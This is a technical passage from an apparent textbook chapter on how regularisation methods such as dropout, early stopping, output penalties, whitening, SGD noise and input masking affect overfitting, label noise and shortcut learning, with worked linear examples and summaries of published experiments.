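A more elaborate penalty may succeed. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separates two effects of dropout. The explicit effect is the change in the average loss, which the derivations above describe. The implicit effect comes from the randomness of the individual updates, much like the effect of training on small random batches, and it disappears when the loss is averaged over the masks. Wei and colleagues derived a substitute for each effect from the derivatives of the model and the loss, and report that these substitutes faithfully replace dropout in practice.

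### Measured effects on overfitting and shortcuts

Dropout's benefit on ordinary test data varies with the dataset and the other settings. Srivastava and colleagues compared several regularisers on handwritten digits using the same architecture. The test error was 1.62 per cent with an L2 penalty, 1.25 per cent with dropout and an L2 penalty, and 1.05 per cent with dropout and a hard limit on the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector. Hinton and colleagues had preferred such a limit to a penalty because it bounds the weights however large an update is, which allowed them to start with a very high learning rate.

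The gain also depended on the amount of data. With 100 or 500 training digits, dropout gave no improvement, because the network could memorise a set that small despite the noise. The gain grew with more data, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem. In the more recent tests by Opperman and colleagues, dropout significantly improved performance on two of ten datasets.

Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, tested dropout against a shortcut. He divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes, means of transport (including horses) and everything else, and added a 2-by-2-pixel square at a random position in each training image, with a different colour for each class. A network trained on one such dataset was almost perfectly accurate on new images with the squares and close to chance on images without them. Lesort tried dropping 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the activations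 just before the last layer, hoping that the network would learn more features. None of these rates improved the results.

The square covers only 4 of an image's 1,024 pixels, so the failure can't be due to a shortcut covering most of the image. But Lesort applied dropout to hidden neurons. Many of these may have encoded the square's colour by the last layer, in which case deleting neurons at random would rarely have removed that information. Lesort did not test dropout on the inputs or in earlier layers, and the study was about continual learning, in which a model trains on a sequence of tasks.

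## Early stopping

In linear regression, early stopping acts much like an L2 penalty, because gradient descent first fits the directions in which the data vary most. Early stopping can therefore protect a model from randomly scattered label errors, which training often fits late. But training fits a strong shortcut early, so stopping can leave a model relying on a shortcut that further training would have removed.

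### Gradient flow

Take again a single feature with variance v and best weight w*, for which the slope of the loss is v(w − w*). When gradient descent takes very small steps, the weight moves almost continuously, a limit known as gradient flow. Let the time t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The weight then changes at the rate

dw/dt = v(w* − w)

and, starting from zero, it reaches

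w(t) = w* × (1 − e⁻ᵛᵗ)

At time t, a feature's weight has reached a fraction 1 − e⁻ᵛᵗ of its best value, where v is the feature's variance. At t = 1, this fraction is more than 99.99 per cent for a feature with variance 10, about 10 per cent for one with variance 0.1, and 0.1 per cent for one with variance 0.001. For correlated features, the same formula applies along each principal direction, with v as the variance in that direction.

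### Equivalence with ridge regression

Ridge regression keeps the fraction v/(v + λ) of each weight. With λ = 1/t, this becomes vt/(1 + vt), so the fraction depends only on vt, as it does for early stopping. When vt is 0.1, early stopping fits 9.5 per cent of a weight and ridge fits 9.1 per cent. When vt is 1, the figures are 63 and 50 per cent, and when it is 10, they are almost 100 and 91 per cent.

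*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) uses this resemblance to prove that the risk of early stopping at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at λ = 1/t, for every t and any set of features. Risk here is the expected squared distance between the fitted and true weights, which is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. The bias comes from the part of each weight that training has yet to fit, and is never larger under early stopping than under ridge. The variance comes from fitted label noise. Early stopping fits at most 1.2985 times as much of any direction as ridge does, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. For predictions on new inputs, the paper proves the same bound only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. With both methods optimally tuned, the average risk of early stopping is between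 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

Early stopping also corresponds exactly to a more elaborate penalty. Ali and colleagues showed that the weights at time t minimise the squared error plus a quadratic penalty whose coefficient along a direction with variance v is

v/(eᵛᵗ − 1)

This coefficient is close to 1/t, the matching ridge coefficient, for directions with low variance and almost zero for directions with high variance. At t = 10, it is 0.058 for a variance of 0.1 and about one hundred-millionth for a variance of 1.9.

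Rudoler and colleagues recovered this penalty from trained models, using the gradient-matching method they later applied to dropout. They generated 1,000 examples with ten independent features and stopped linear regression after 500 steps. The penalty matrix has 55 free entries, but one trained model gives only ten equations, one per weight. They therefore combined models trained on ten different datasets, and recovered the matrix that the theory predicts.

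A simpler penalty, with one coefficient per feature, was also fitted to a single trained model. It differed from the theoretical matrix, yet training to convergence with it gave exactly the early-stopped weights. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because ten free coefficients can almost always satisfy ten equations. Many penalties would reproduce one set of weights, so the agreement across ten datasets is the better test of the theory.

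Whether early stopping or ridge regression predicts better depends on the problem. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that when the linear model is correct, the prediction error of early stopping is at most a constant factor larger than ridge's. On some problems, ridge's error is larger by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even with the best λ. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reports that, in a setting where tuned ridge is the best possible benchmark, early stopping matches it only in degenerate cases. The two results are compatible because early stopping can be worse than ridge in that setting by only a constant factor.

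### The running example with early stopping

The equal-scale solution, (1, 0), is again half of (1, 1), with variance 1.9, plus half of (1, −1), with variance 0.1. At t = 1, training has fitted 85 per cent of the first half and 9.5 per cent of the second:

0.425 × (1, 1) + 0.048 × (1, −1) = (0.473, 0.378)

At t = 10 it has fitted all of the first half and 63 per cent of the second, which gives (0.816, 0.184). The table includes the large-scale version, again with weights per standard deviation.

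| Time t | Equal-scale weights (x, s) | Large-scale weights (x, s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.091, 0.082) | (0.047, 0.795) |
| 1 | (0.473, 0.378) | (0.195, 0.730) |
| 10 | (0.816, 0.184) | (0.846, 0.139) |
| 50 | (0.997, 0.003) | (1.000, 0.000) |

Both weights rise at first because x and s usually agree and using either one lowers the loss. After the model has fitted what they share, the remaining gradient slowly moves weight from s to x. Reliance on s peaks at 0.40 in the equal-scale version (t ≈ 1.6) and 0.84 in the large-scale version (t ≈ 0.19). Both peaks are higher than the maxima under an L2 penalty, 0.31 and 0.74. At the large-scale peak, the weight on x is only 0.07. A model stopped there has a mean squared error of 0.17 in the training population, which rises to 1.58 if s loses its connection with x.

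With longer training, early stopping can leave a model less reliant on s than the matching ridge penalty does. At t = 10 in the large-scale version, the weight on s is 0.139, compared with 0.306 under ridge at λ = 0.1. This is because the shrinkage in each direction decays exponentially during training, while some of it remains under ridge.

The number of steps needed to reach a given t depends on the largest variance, because the discrete-step results of Ali and colleagues require a step size below one divided by that variance. At that limit, reaching t = 10 takes 19 steps in the equal-scale version and 258 in the large-scale version, where the largest variance is 25.8. With a fixed number of steps, training is therefore more likely to end while the model still relies on an enlarged shortcut. In nonlinear networks the reliance may not fade at all, since a feature learned early can suppress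 the learning of others, as the next section explains.

### Random label errors

Early stopping works well against random label errors in linear regression. In the earlier example with 100 noisy labels, stopping at t = 10 cuts the typical error along the direction with variance 0.01 from 1 to about 0.095 and leaves the error along the direction with variance 1 at 0.1. Ridge with λ = 0.1 gives almost the same result.

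Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs form K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label.
- The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes are at least δ apart.
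- In every cluster, the share of wrong labels is at most δ/8.
- The network is wide enough for the number of clusters, and gradient descent trains only its hidden layer, using the squared loss and a prescribed step size.

Under these conditions, the network very probably gives the true label for every input in the clusters, including mislabelled training examples, after a number of steps that is at most of order K if the clusters are well separated. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, δ is 2, so the theorem allows up to 25 per cent of the labels in each cluster to be wrong.

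Suppose a cluster has 100 examples whose true label is 1, but 20 of them are mislabelled −1. Early in training, the network responds similarly to nearly identical inputs, so its output moves towards the average label, 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to −1. The network can fit the 20 wrong labels only by giving very different outputs to nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues proved that this requires the weights to move far from their starting values. The required distance grows as the clusters become tighter.

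In experiments on handwritten digits, up to half of the training labels were replaced with random ones. A four-layer network stopped early still gave the true label for nearly 100 per cent of the training images. After 200 passes through the data, the same kind of network had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did worse on new images.

### Systematic errors and planted triggers

The theorem holds even if the wrong labels are not random, as long as they are a small enough minority in every cluster. Consistent errors break this condition. In the earlier example of huskies labelled as wolves, every label in the husky cluster is wrong, so the cluster's average label is "wolf" and the network learns the mistake as quickly as it learns any correct label.

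A planted trigger is a mark, such as a small sticker, that an attacker adds to some training images along with a chosen label, so that the trained model later assigns that label to any image with the mark. If the mark is visible enough to move the images out of their original clusters, they form their own cluster, in which the labels are consistently wrong. This cluster is also likely to be far smaller than the others, which violates the theorem's assumption of equal sizes. The theorem covers a trigger only if the mark is faint enough to leave the images inside their original clusters and the marked images are a small minority there.

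A rare trigger can still produce a strong gradient. In a linear model, a feature that equals 10 in 1 per cent of images and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.99. Training therefore fits it about as fast as an ordinary feature with variance 1, long before it fits scattered errors along low-variance directions.

### Recent evidence on label noise

Early stopping still has a clear theoretical advantage in some settings. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied logistic models with more weights than examples. With early stopping, the loss on new data approaches the best possible value, but if training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and so does this loss. Any model that fits every training label can also need exponentially more examples than an early-stopped one to reach a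 low classification error rate.

Early stopping may no longer benefit large image classifiers. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Shallow models and models with fixed features became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every random label, so stopping early gave no visible benefit. The result also held with several other training methods, and when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

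They reproduced this behaviour mathematically in a kernel model, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Such a model has a linear part, which learns the general rule, and a nonlinear part, which allows it to fit individual examples. Even after fitting every training label, it treats new inputs as ridge regression would, with a built-in penalty b equal to the strength of the nonlinear part divided by that of the linear part. Early stopping helps only if

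b < π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

where ε is the share of random labels. With 20 per cent random labels the threshold is 1.45, and a kernel with a larger b already has enough regularisation. For one kernel they examined in detail, early stopping helped only when more than 26 per cent of the labels were random, and then by a few tenths of a percentage point. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open whether deep networks avoid the harm in the same way.

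Training does not always fit wrong labels last, either. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with a share of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly before the correct ones. Liu and Lu suggest that, when every step uses the whole dataset, a wrongly labelled example can contribute a larger gradient than a correct one. In modular addition, similar inputs do not share an answer, so the data lack the clusters that Li and colleagues' theorem assumes. However, Liu and Lu also saw wrong labels fitted faster at first on handwritten digits, which do resemble one another within a class, although probably not as closely as the theorem requires.

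### The choice of validation data

The best stopping time depends on the true weights and the noise, which engineers do not know, so in practice they stop training when the loss on a held-out validation set has not improved for some time. Random errors in the validation labels mostly raise the measured loss without favouring any particular mistake. But if the same annotators labelled both the training and validation sets and mistook huskies for wolves, a model that learns this mistake also scores better on the validation set.

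A validation set from the same source as the training data also contains the shortcut. The earlier variant of the running example with a noisy measurement of x shows the consequence. The mean squared error at two points in training is:

| Validation data | t ≈ 0.7 | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| s unrelated to x | 0.61 | 0.99 |

On data from the same source as the training data, the error falls throughout training, so the early stopping rule never ends training. On data in which s is unrelated to x, the error is lowest at t ≈ 0.7 and then rises by more than half. Early stopping would reduce the harm here, but choosing when to stop requires a validation set without the shortcut.

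Average accuracy hides the harm if few validation examples contradict the shortcut, as on Waterbirds. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network in which the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input usually matches the label. They proved that if the third input is wrong rarely enough, the network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where that input matches the label and zero on examples where it does not.

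Using validation data without the shortcut can also cause training to stop too early. In the large-scale version of the running example, the error on such data starts at 1, dips very slightly, climbs to about 1.58 at t ≈ 0.19, and then falls to 0.04 by t = 10. A rule that stopped at the first sustained rise would end training almost immediately, before the model had learned to use x. Engineers also need to know what the shortcut is to collect such data, as they did for the tests on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in a later section.

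## How strong features suppress weaker ones, and penalties designed to prevent it

In the running example, full training removed the shortcut because the squared loss kept shifting weight from s to x. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, where an image contributes almost nothing to the gradient once the model classifies it correctly and confidently. If a shortcut lets the model do this for most images early in training, little gradient remains for learning the core feature, and longer training may not correct the model.

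### Gradient starvation

For two classes labelled −1 and 1, cross-entropy is the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The margin m is the label times the model's output, so it is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The slope of the loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.047 at m = 3 and 0.0067 at m = 5.

Suppose a photograph of a boat has label 1, core feature x = 1 and an enlarged shortcut s = 5. With both weights at zero, the gradient has size 0.5 for x and 2.5 for s. A step of size 0.4 raises the weights to 0.2 and 1, so the output becomes 0.2 + 5 = 5.2. The gradient for x is now 0.0055, about a ninetieth of its starting size. Without the shortcut, the output would be 0.2 and the gradient for x would still be 0.45. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally describes this effect.

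Images that contradict the shortcut still produce large gradients, but there are few of them. A classification version of the running example shows how far they can correct the model. Let x equal the label in every image, and let s agree with the label in 95 per cent of images and have the opposite sign in the rest. The correlation between x and s is then 0.9, as before. The table shows the large-scale version under gradient flow, with weights per standard deviation.

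| Time t | Squared loss, weights (x, s) | Logistic loss, weights (x, s) | Logistic gradient for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.2, 2.4) | 0.11 |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.1) | (1.0, 2.2) | 0.08 |
| 100 | (1, 0) | (3.6, 1.5) | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | (1, 0) | (6.0, 1.5) | 0.001 |

Under the logistic loss, the model misclassifies new images that contradict the shortcut until t ≈ 24, compared with t ≈ 3.3 under the squared loss. Part of the delay comes from the logistic loss starting with a smaller gradient. The weight on x eventually dominates, but the weight on s approaches ½ log 19 ≈ 1.47 instead of returning to zero.

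Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. They studied networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay that were wide enough to behave like linear models during training. They proved that when two features overlap on the same examples in this setting, the stronger one always starves the weaker.

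They also trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two classes of points in the plane. In one arrangement, separating the classes required both coordinates, and the network learned a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap that made the horizontal coordinate sufficient, and the network then did not use the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

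Starvation can also be useful. If the strong features still work on new data and the weak ones are chance patterns, it reduces overfitting.

### The XOR theorem

LaBonte and Muthukumar give the strongest proof that a shortcut can block a core feature. Their two-layer network has to learn whether two inputs differ (the XOR function, which is the core feature), while a third input, the shortcut, usually predicts the label. Most of the network's inputs are irrelevant. At first the weights on the core feature and the shortcut both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start because it correlates with the label on its own, while neither core input does. Once the shortcut produces large margins on most examples, the gradient for the core feature becomes exponentially small.

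The theorem applies when the number of training examples would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, up to a very slowly growing factor in one of its two cases. It also requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than 1/log d.

If the share of exceptions stays constant, the evidence is more encouraging but less rigorous. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network learned XOR when exceptions were common enough. The weights on the shortcut grew, then shrank, but did not disappear, and separate groups of neurons handled the shortcut and the core feature. An idealised analysis of one neuron gives the core feature's growth rate as

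2r(1 − r) log((1 − r)/r)

where r is the share of exceptions. If the core weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of training time at r = 5 per cent and about 400 at r = 0.1 per cent.

Yang, Gan, Dziugaite and Mirzasoleiman (2023) found that a spurious feature with little noise relative to its signal almost completely determines the network's output on most examples. They also proved that the network's outputs early in training can be used to identify which examples contain the feature.

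### The max-margin limit

If some linear model classifies every training example correctly, the logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling such a model's weights always lowers the loss. Gradient descent increases the weights without limit, and their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among models with a margin of at least 1 on every example. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, note that logistic regression with an L2 penalty also converges to this classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero.

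Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that this preference is a main cause of shortcut learning. Even when the core feature alone would classify every image correctly, a model may use the shortcut for most images and memorise the exceptions, because that requires smaller weights.

For example, suppose there are 100 training images, and s agrees with the label in 95. Each image also has a unique detail, such as a particular pattern of leaves, which we represent as a feature of size 10 that is zero in every other image. A model that uses only x needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. In the large-scale version, the max-margin classifier has weights per standard deviation of 0.181 on x and 0.709 on s, plus small weights on the details. Its sum of squared raw weights is only 0.181. It classifies all 100 training images correctly, but misclassifies every new image in which s disagrees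 with the label, because new images lack the memorised details.

These weights equal the ridge weights at λ = 1 from the section on L2 penalties. If x and s together leave an image's margin short of 1 by e, the image's own detail must make up the difference. This takes a weight of e/10, which adds e²/100 to the sum of squared weights. Summed over 100 images, these additions equal the mean squared error, so the max-margin problem becomes ridge regression. With equal scales, the weights are (0.373, 0.282), which also match the ridge solution.

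For n such images, the matching λ is 100/n. With 10,000 images, the large-scale weights are (0.95, 0.04), so this form of the bias weakens as the dataset grows if the details stay the same size.

### Penalties on outputs

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the model's outputs before their conversion into probabilities:

average logistic loss + ½λ × average squared output

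For a single image, the loss and the penalty balance where 1/(1 + eᵐ) = λm. At λ = 0.1 this gives a margin of about 1.63. Training lowers larger margins and raises smaller ones, so the model's confidence can't keep growing on images that the shortcut classifies easily. In the 95 per cent example without individual details, the solution is about (1.63, 0) on either scale, because any weight on s would give the two groups of images different margins.

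The same penalty works in the original running example with squared loss. We minimise ½E[(ŷ − x)²] + ½λE[ŷ²], where ŷ is the output. The best output is x/(1 + λ), so the weights at λ = 1 are (0.5, 0) on both scales. An ordinary L2 penalty of the same strength gave weights of (0.373, 0.282) on one scale and (0.181, 0.709) on the other. Spreading s over 25 pixels makes no difference either, because the penalty depends only on the output.

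Puli and colleagues developed other penalties for controlling margins. Holstege and colleagues restate a theorem from Puli and colleagues on when equal margins are desirable. Suppose x equals the label, s is an enlarged shortcut that sometimes fails, and every image contains independent random noise. If there are fewer features than images, a linear model with the same positive margin on every image uses only x. Any weight on s would give images where the shortcut works different margins from images where it fails, and there are too few noise features to even them out.

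The effect of spectral decoupling depends on the number of features. In the example with 100 individual details, the model can give every image the same margin while still relying on s. Training from zero weights with spectral decoupling then only rescales the max-margin solution, without changing its direction.

### Whitening

Whitening changes the inputs but keeps the same form of penalty. It replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations, each rescaled to variance 1. Ridge regression shrinks high-variance directions less than others, and whitening removes this advantage by making the variance equal in every direction. Standardising each feature separately does not achieve this, because it leaves the correlations between features.

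In the equal-scale version, the principal directions have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. After whitening, both have variance 1, and ridge regression at λ = 1 keeps half of each:

0.25 × (1, 1) + 0.25 × (1, −1) = (0.5, 0)

For a linear model on centred data, an L2 penalty on the weights after whitening the features is equivalent to a penalty on the outputs, because the sum of the squared whitened weights equals the mean squared output. Holstege and colleagues prove that spectral decoupling in a linear classifier on centred data is therefore logistic regression with an L2 penalty on whitened features.

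Whitening can help even when a model has more features than examples. Holstege and colleagues analysed data in which the core feature and the shortcut vary slightly within each class and many other features contain only noise. As the numbers of examples and noise features grow together, the whitened max-margin classifier's weights on the core feature and the shortcut approach fixed values. In their simulation settings, where the shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time and is five times the size of the core feature, their formula gives effects on the output of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the shortcut. Their theorem assumes that the total size of the noise stays fixed as the sample grows. The 100-image example instead combines a small sample with large individual details, and whitening leaves its max-margin classifier unchanged.

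### Experimental results

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of training images but in only 10 per cent of test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model using shape alone could reach at most 75 per cent accuracy.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68.4% |
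| Standard training on grey images | 73.0% |

The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned the colour. On blank images with the misleading colours, it scored 9.4 per cent, the same as the network with standard training. However, its colour-based predictions had low enough confidence for the digit's shape to outweigh the colour when both were present, whereas the standard network's had very high confidence. The researchers tuned every method on the test environment, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

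The CelebA task was to tell blond from dark hair, and only 0.85 per cent of training images showed blond men. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35 to 83.24 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.61 to 91.64 per cent. The version of spectral decoupling used here pulled the outputs towards a separate target for each class rather than towards zero, so it had four settings to tune. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which uses labels for the spurious feature during training, reached 87.78 per cent in the worst group.

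Holstege and colleagues whitened the features from the last hidden layer of networks already trained on each task, then fitted a logistic classifier to them. They chose the L2 penalty by accuracy averaged over classes, without using labels for the shortcut. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over untreated features and by 23.6 points over standardised features, which did worse than untreated ones. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut.

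Whitening removes the advantage of high-variance features, which helps only if the spurious features are among them. On MultiNLI, the classifier relied more on low-variance directions after whitening, but its worst-group accuracy hardly changed. To explain this, Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature and may be necessary for some correct answers.

### Limits of margin control and whitening

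Controlling margins does not remove every cause of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* breaks a linear network's output into eigenfunctions, which correspond to the principal directions of the data. It models the data as clusters, with most examples in the clusters that contain the shortcut. Directions towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so training fits them first. These directions can also keep more influence after training converges.

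Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin. Under squared loss, the final weight for the direction of a cluster containing a share π of the data has size

π/(σ² + π)

where σ² is the variance within clusters. The variance occupies the same place in this formula as λ does in ridge regression. With σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5 per cent gets 0.33. If the clusters had no spread, both weights would be 1.

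The paper proves that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, the boundary between the classes approaches the one that squared loss gives. If training already uses squared loss, the penalty does not move the boundary. Both boundaries can favour the shortcut, so large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning. In a test with four clusters in the plane, a two-layer network behaved as the theorem predicts.

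The running example with a noisy measurement of x shows the same limit. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.275 on the measured core feature and 0.652 on s. At λ = 1, whitening with ridge or a penalty on squared outputs halves both weights, so the model depends on s as much relative to x as before. An ordinary L2 penalty does better here, with weights of 0.284 and 0.322.

Whitening also removes much of ridge regression's protection against chance patterns. In the earlier example with 100 noisy labels, ridge at λ = 0.1 cut the typical error along a direction with variance 0.01 from 1 to about 0.09. After whitening, the same λ cuts it only to about 0.91.

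The problem is worst when there are about as many features as examples. Some directions in the sample then have almost no variance. Whitening magnifies these directions enormously, which lets a classifier use them to memorise exceptions. Plain whitening performed poorly in this case in simulations by Holstege and colleagues, so they used an estimator that adjusts the measured variances before rescaling. It slightly improved average results on the two image datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

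### Noise in stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) calculates each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise may itself weaken shortcuts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that, at small but finite learning rates, SGD behaves roughly as if the loss included a penalty on the size of each batch's gradient, with a strength proportional to the learning rate. The average squared batch gradient is the squared gradient of the whole dataset plus the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the batch size. Full-batch gradient descent penalises only the first term.

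The two parts can favour different features. In the 95 per cent example with the enlarged shortcut, a model that uses only s can reach a loss of about 0.20. The table compares this model with one that uses only x and has the same loss.

| Model | Squared full gradient | Variance between examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only x | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Uses only s | 0.01 | 1.23 |

The full-gradient penalty favours the shortcut, because small changes to the shortcut model's weights would reduce its loss by almost nothing. The variance penalty favours the core feature, because under the shortcut model the exceptions produce much larger gradients than the other images. In this small example, the variance penalty outweighs the full-gradient penalty only when each batch contains a single image.

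Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, proved that SGD reduces reliance on spurious features in linear models, and found the same effect in deep networks on several benchmarks. The effect grew with larger learning rates and smaller batches. Full-batch gradient descent did not reduce reliance and could even increase it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives a simpler explanation, that batches without a snowy husky do not reinforce an accidental link between dogs and snow. That may explain the loss of a rare association, but it fits less well for a shortcut present in 95 per cent of images, which appears in nearly every batch.

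Other experiments support this. *The Silent Helper* reports that strengthening this effect of SGD raises worst-group accuracy by more than the general improvement in performance can explain. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that high learning rates improved robustness across several datasets and models.

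These findings do not contradict the XOR theorem, although LaBonte and Muthukumar also train their network with SGD. Their proof requires a shortcut that is almost always right and batches much larger than the number of inputs, which leave little noise in each step.

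## Removing inputs and forcing information through named concepts

The penalties in the previous sections leave the spurious feature available to the model. Deleting the feature from the inputs is the simplest architectural restriction, and training cannot undo it. It fails if the engineer deletes the wrong feature or if the model can reconstruct the deleted one from other inputs. A concept bottleneck instead restricts the model to named concepts that the engineer chooses, though in practice other information often leaks through.

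### Deleting an input

If an engineer deletes s from the running example, full training gives x a weight of 1 in both versions. The enlarged s had a starting gradient of 4.5, but the model no longer has a weight on s to update. If the engineer deletes x instead, mistaking it for the spurious feature, training puts a weight of 0.9 on s. The mean squared error is then 0.19 in the training population and rises to 1.81 if s is no longer correlated with x.

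Deletion has a drawback when the model has only a noisy measurement of the core feature. In the earlier variant with a noisy x, a model without s has a larger error in the training population than a model with s, but a much smaller error if s loses its connection with x. An engineer who tests only on data from the original source will see only the larger error.

### Proxies

A proxy is an input that partly reveals another input. Suppose the developers of the pneumonia detector from the first section delete the hospital's name from the records of two equally large hospitals. The scanner model, the patient's postcode and the brightness of the image remain. If each of these independently identifies the right hospital for 80 per cent of patients, a majority vote of the three is right for 89.6 per cent. A majority vote of seven such proxies is right for 96.7 per cent.

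A model will use proxies for a deleted input if they lower the loss. In the variant with a noisy core feature, suppose the inputs also include ten proxies, each equal to s plus independent noise of variance 1. After the engineer deletes s, training puts a total weight of 0.54 on the proxies, compared with 0.65 on s before the deletion. If s loses its connection with x, the error rises from 0.17 to 0.80.

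The engineer could also delete the proxies, but core features are often proxies themselves. In the running example, x accounts for 81 per cent of the variance of s, so removing every input that predicts s would also remove x.

### Cutting out a region or penalising sensitivity to it

An engineer can mark the spurious region of an image with a mask, then blank out that region before the model receives the image. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the image intact and penalise the model's sensitivity to the masked pixels. The penalty needs masks only during training, but blanking also needs them for every new image.

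In a linear model, the sensitivity to an input is its weight, so the penalty is an L2 penalty on the masked inputs alone. If x is exact, any strength gives the right solution, (1, 0). With the noisy measurement of x, reliance on s depends on the strength and on the scale of s:

| Defence | Reliance on s, equal-scale | Reliance on s, large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Penalty on s, λ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
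| Penalty on s, λ = 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Deleting s | 0 | 0 |

Blanking out a spurious feature can create a new one. In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs for detecting cancer, about half of the benign images contain coloured patches and the cancerous ones do not. Blanking the patches would leave holes only in benign images, so a model could use the holes to identify benign images, as it had used the patches.

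R³ ("right for the right reasons") penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the masked pixels of each training image. In a nonlinear network, this gradient can be close to zero for one image and large for an almost identical one. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore proposes instead penalising the largest gradient that occurs as the masked pixels vary within a set range. If that gradient is at most δ, a change of size ε within the range can move the output by at most δε. Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so one version, Adv-R⁴, searches for it by gradient steps and another, Cert-R⁴, calculates an upper bound.

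The methods were tested on handwritten digits with a grey patch in a random corner. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. A second dataset had photographs of skin with coloured patches.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, digits | Worst-group accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.4% | 48.4% |
| R³ | 85.4% | 68.3% |
| Adv-R⁴ | 89.5% | 70.5% |
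| Cert-R⁴ | 94.7% | 78.1% |

For most methods, these results depended heavily on weight decay. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of training images with masks and kept all other settings the same, accuracy barely changed for any method that used weight decay. On the digits, changing the weight decay from its tuned value made R³ much worse, while changing the share of masks made no difference. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight decay, rather than the penalty on masked pixels, may have produced much of the robustness that earlier studies reported. Weight decay may have helped here because an L2 penalty favours features spread over many inputs, and the digit covers more pixels than the patch.

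Cert-R⁴ needed no weight decay on the digits, and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks. When the researchers lowered the weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, R³ deteriorated quickly as masks became scarcer, but Cert-R⁴ did not. On the skin photographs, weight decay again had a large effect, and most methods did slightly worse with fewer masks. However, Cert-R⁴ rapidly loses accuracy when the number of layers changes.

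Of the mask errors, masks that were too large did the most damage because they suppressed core features, while masks that were too small did little harm. Ghitu and colleagues did not compare their penalties with blanking. On the digits, blanking all four corners would have removed the shortcut completely, probably without removing much of the digits themselves, since they rarely reach the corners.

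### Linear concept erasure

A deep network may spread a spurious feature over many neurons in a hidden layer, so there may be no single input to delete. Linear concept erasure instead edits the layer's activations, the numbers its neurons produce. The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It whitens the activations, removes every direction that covaries with the concept, and reverses the whitening.

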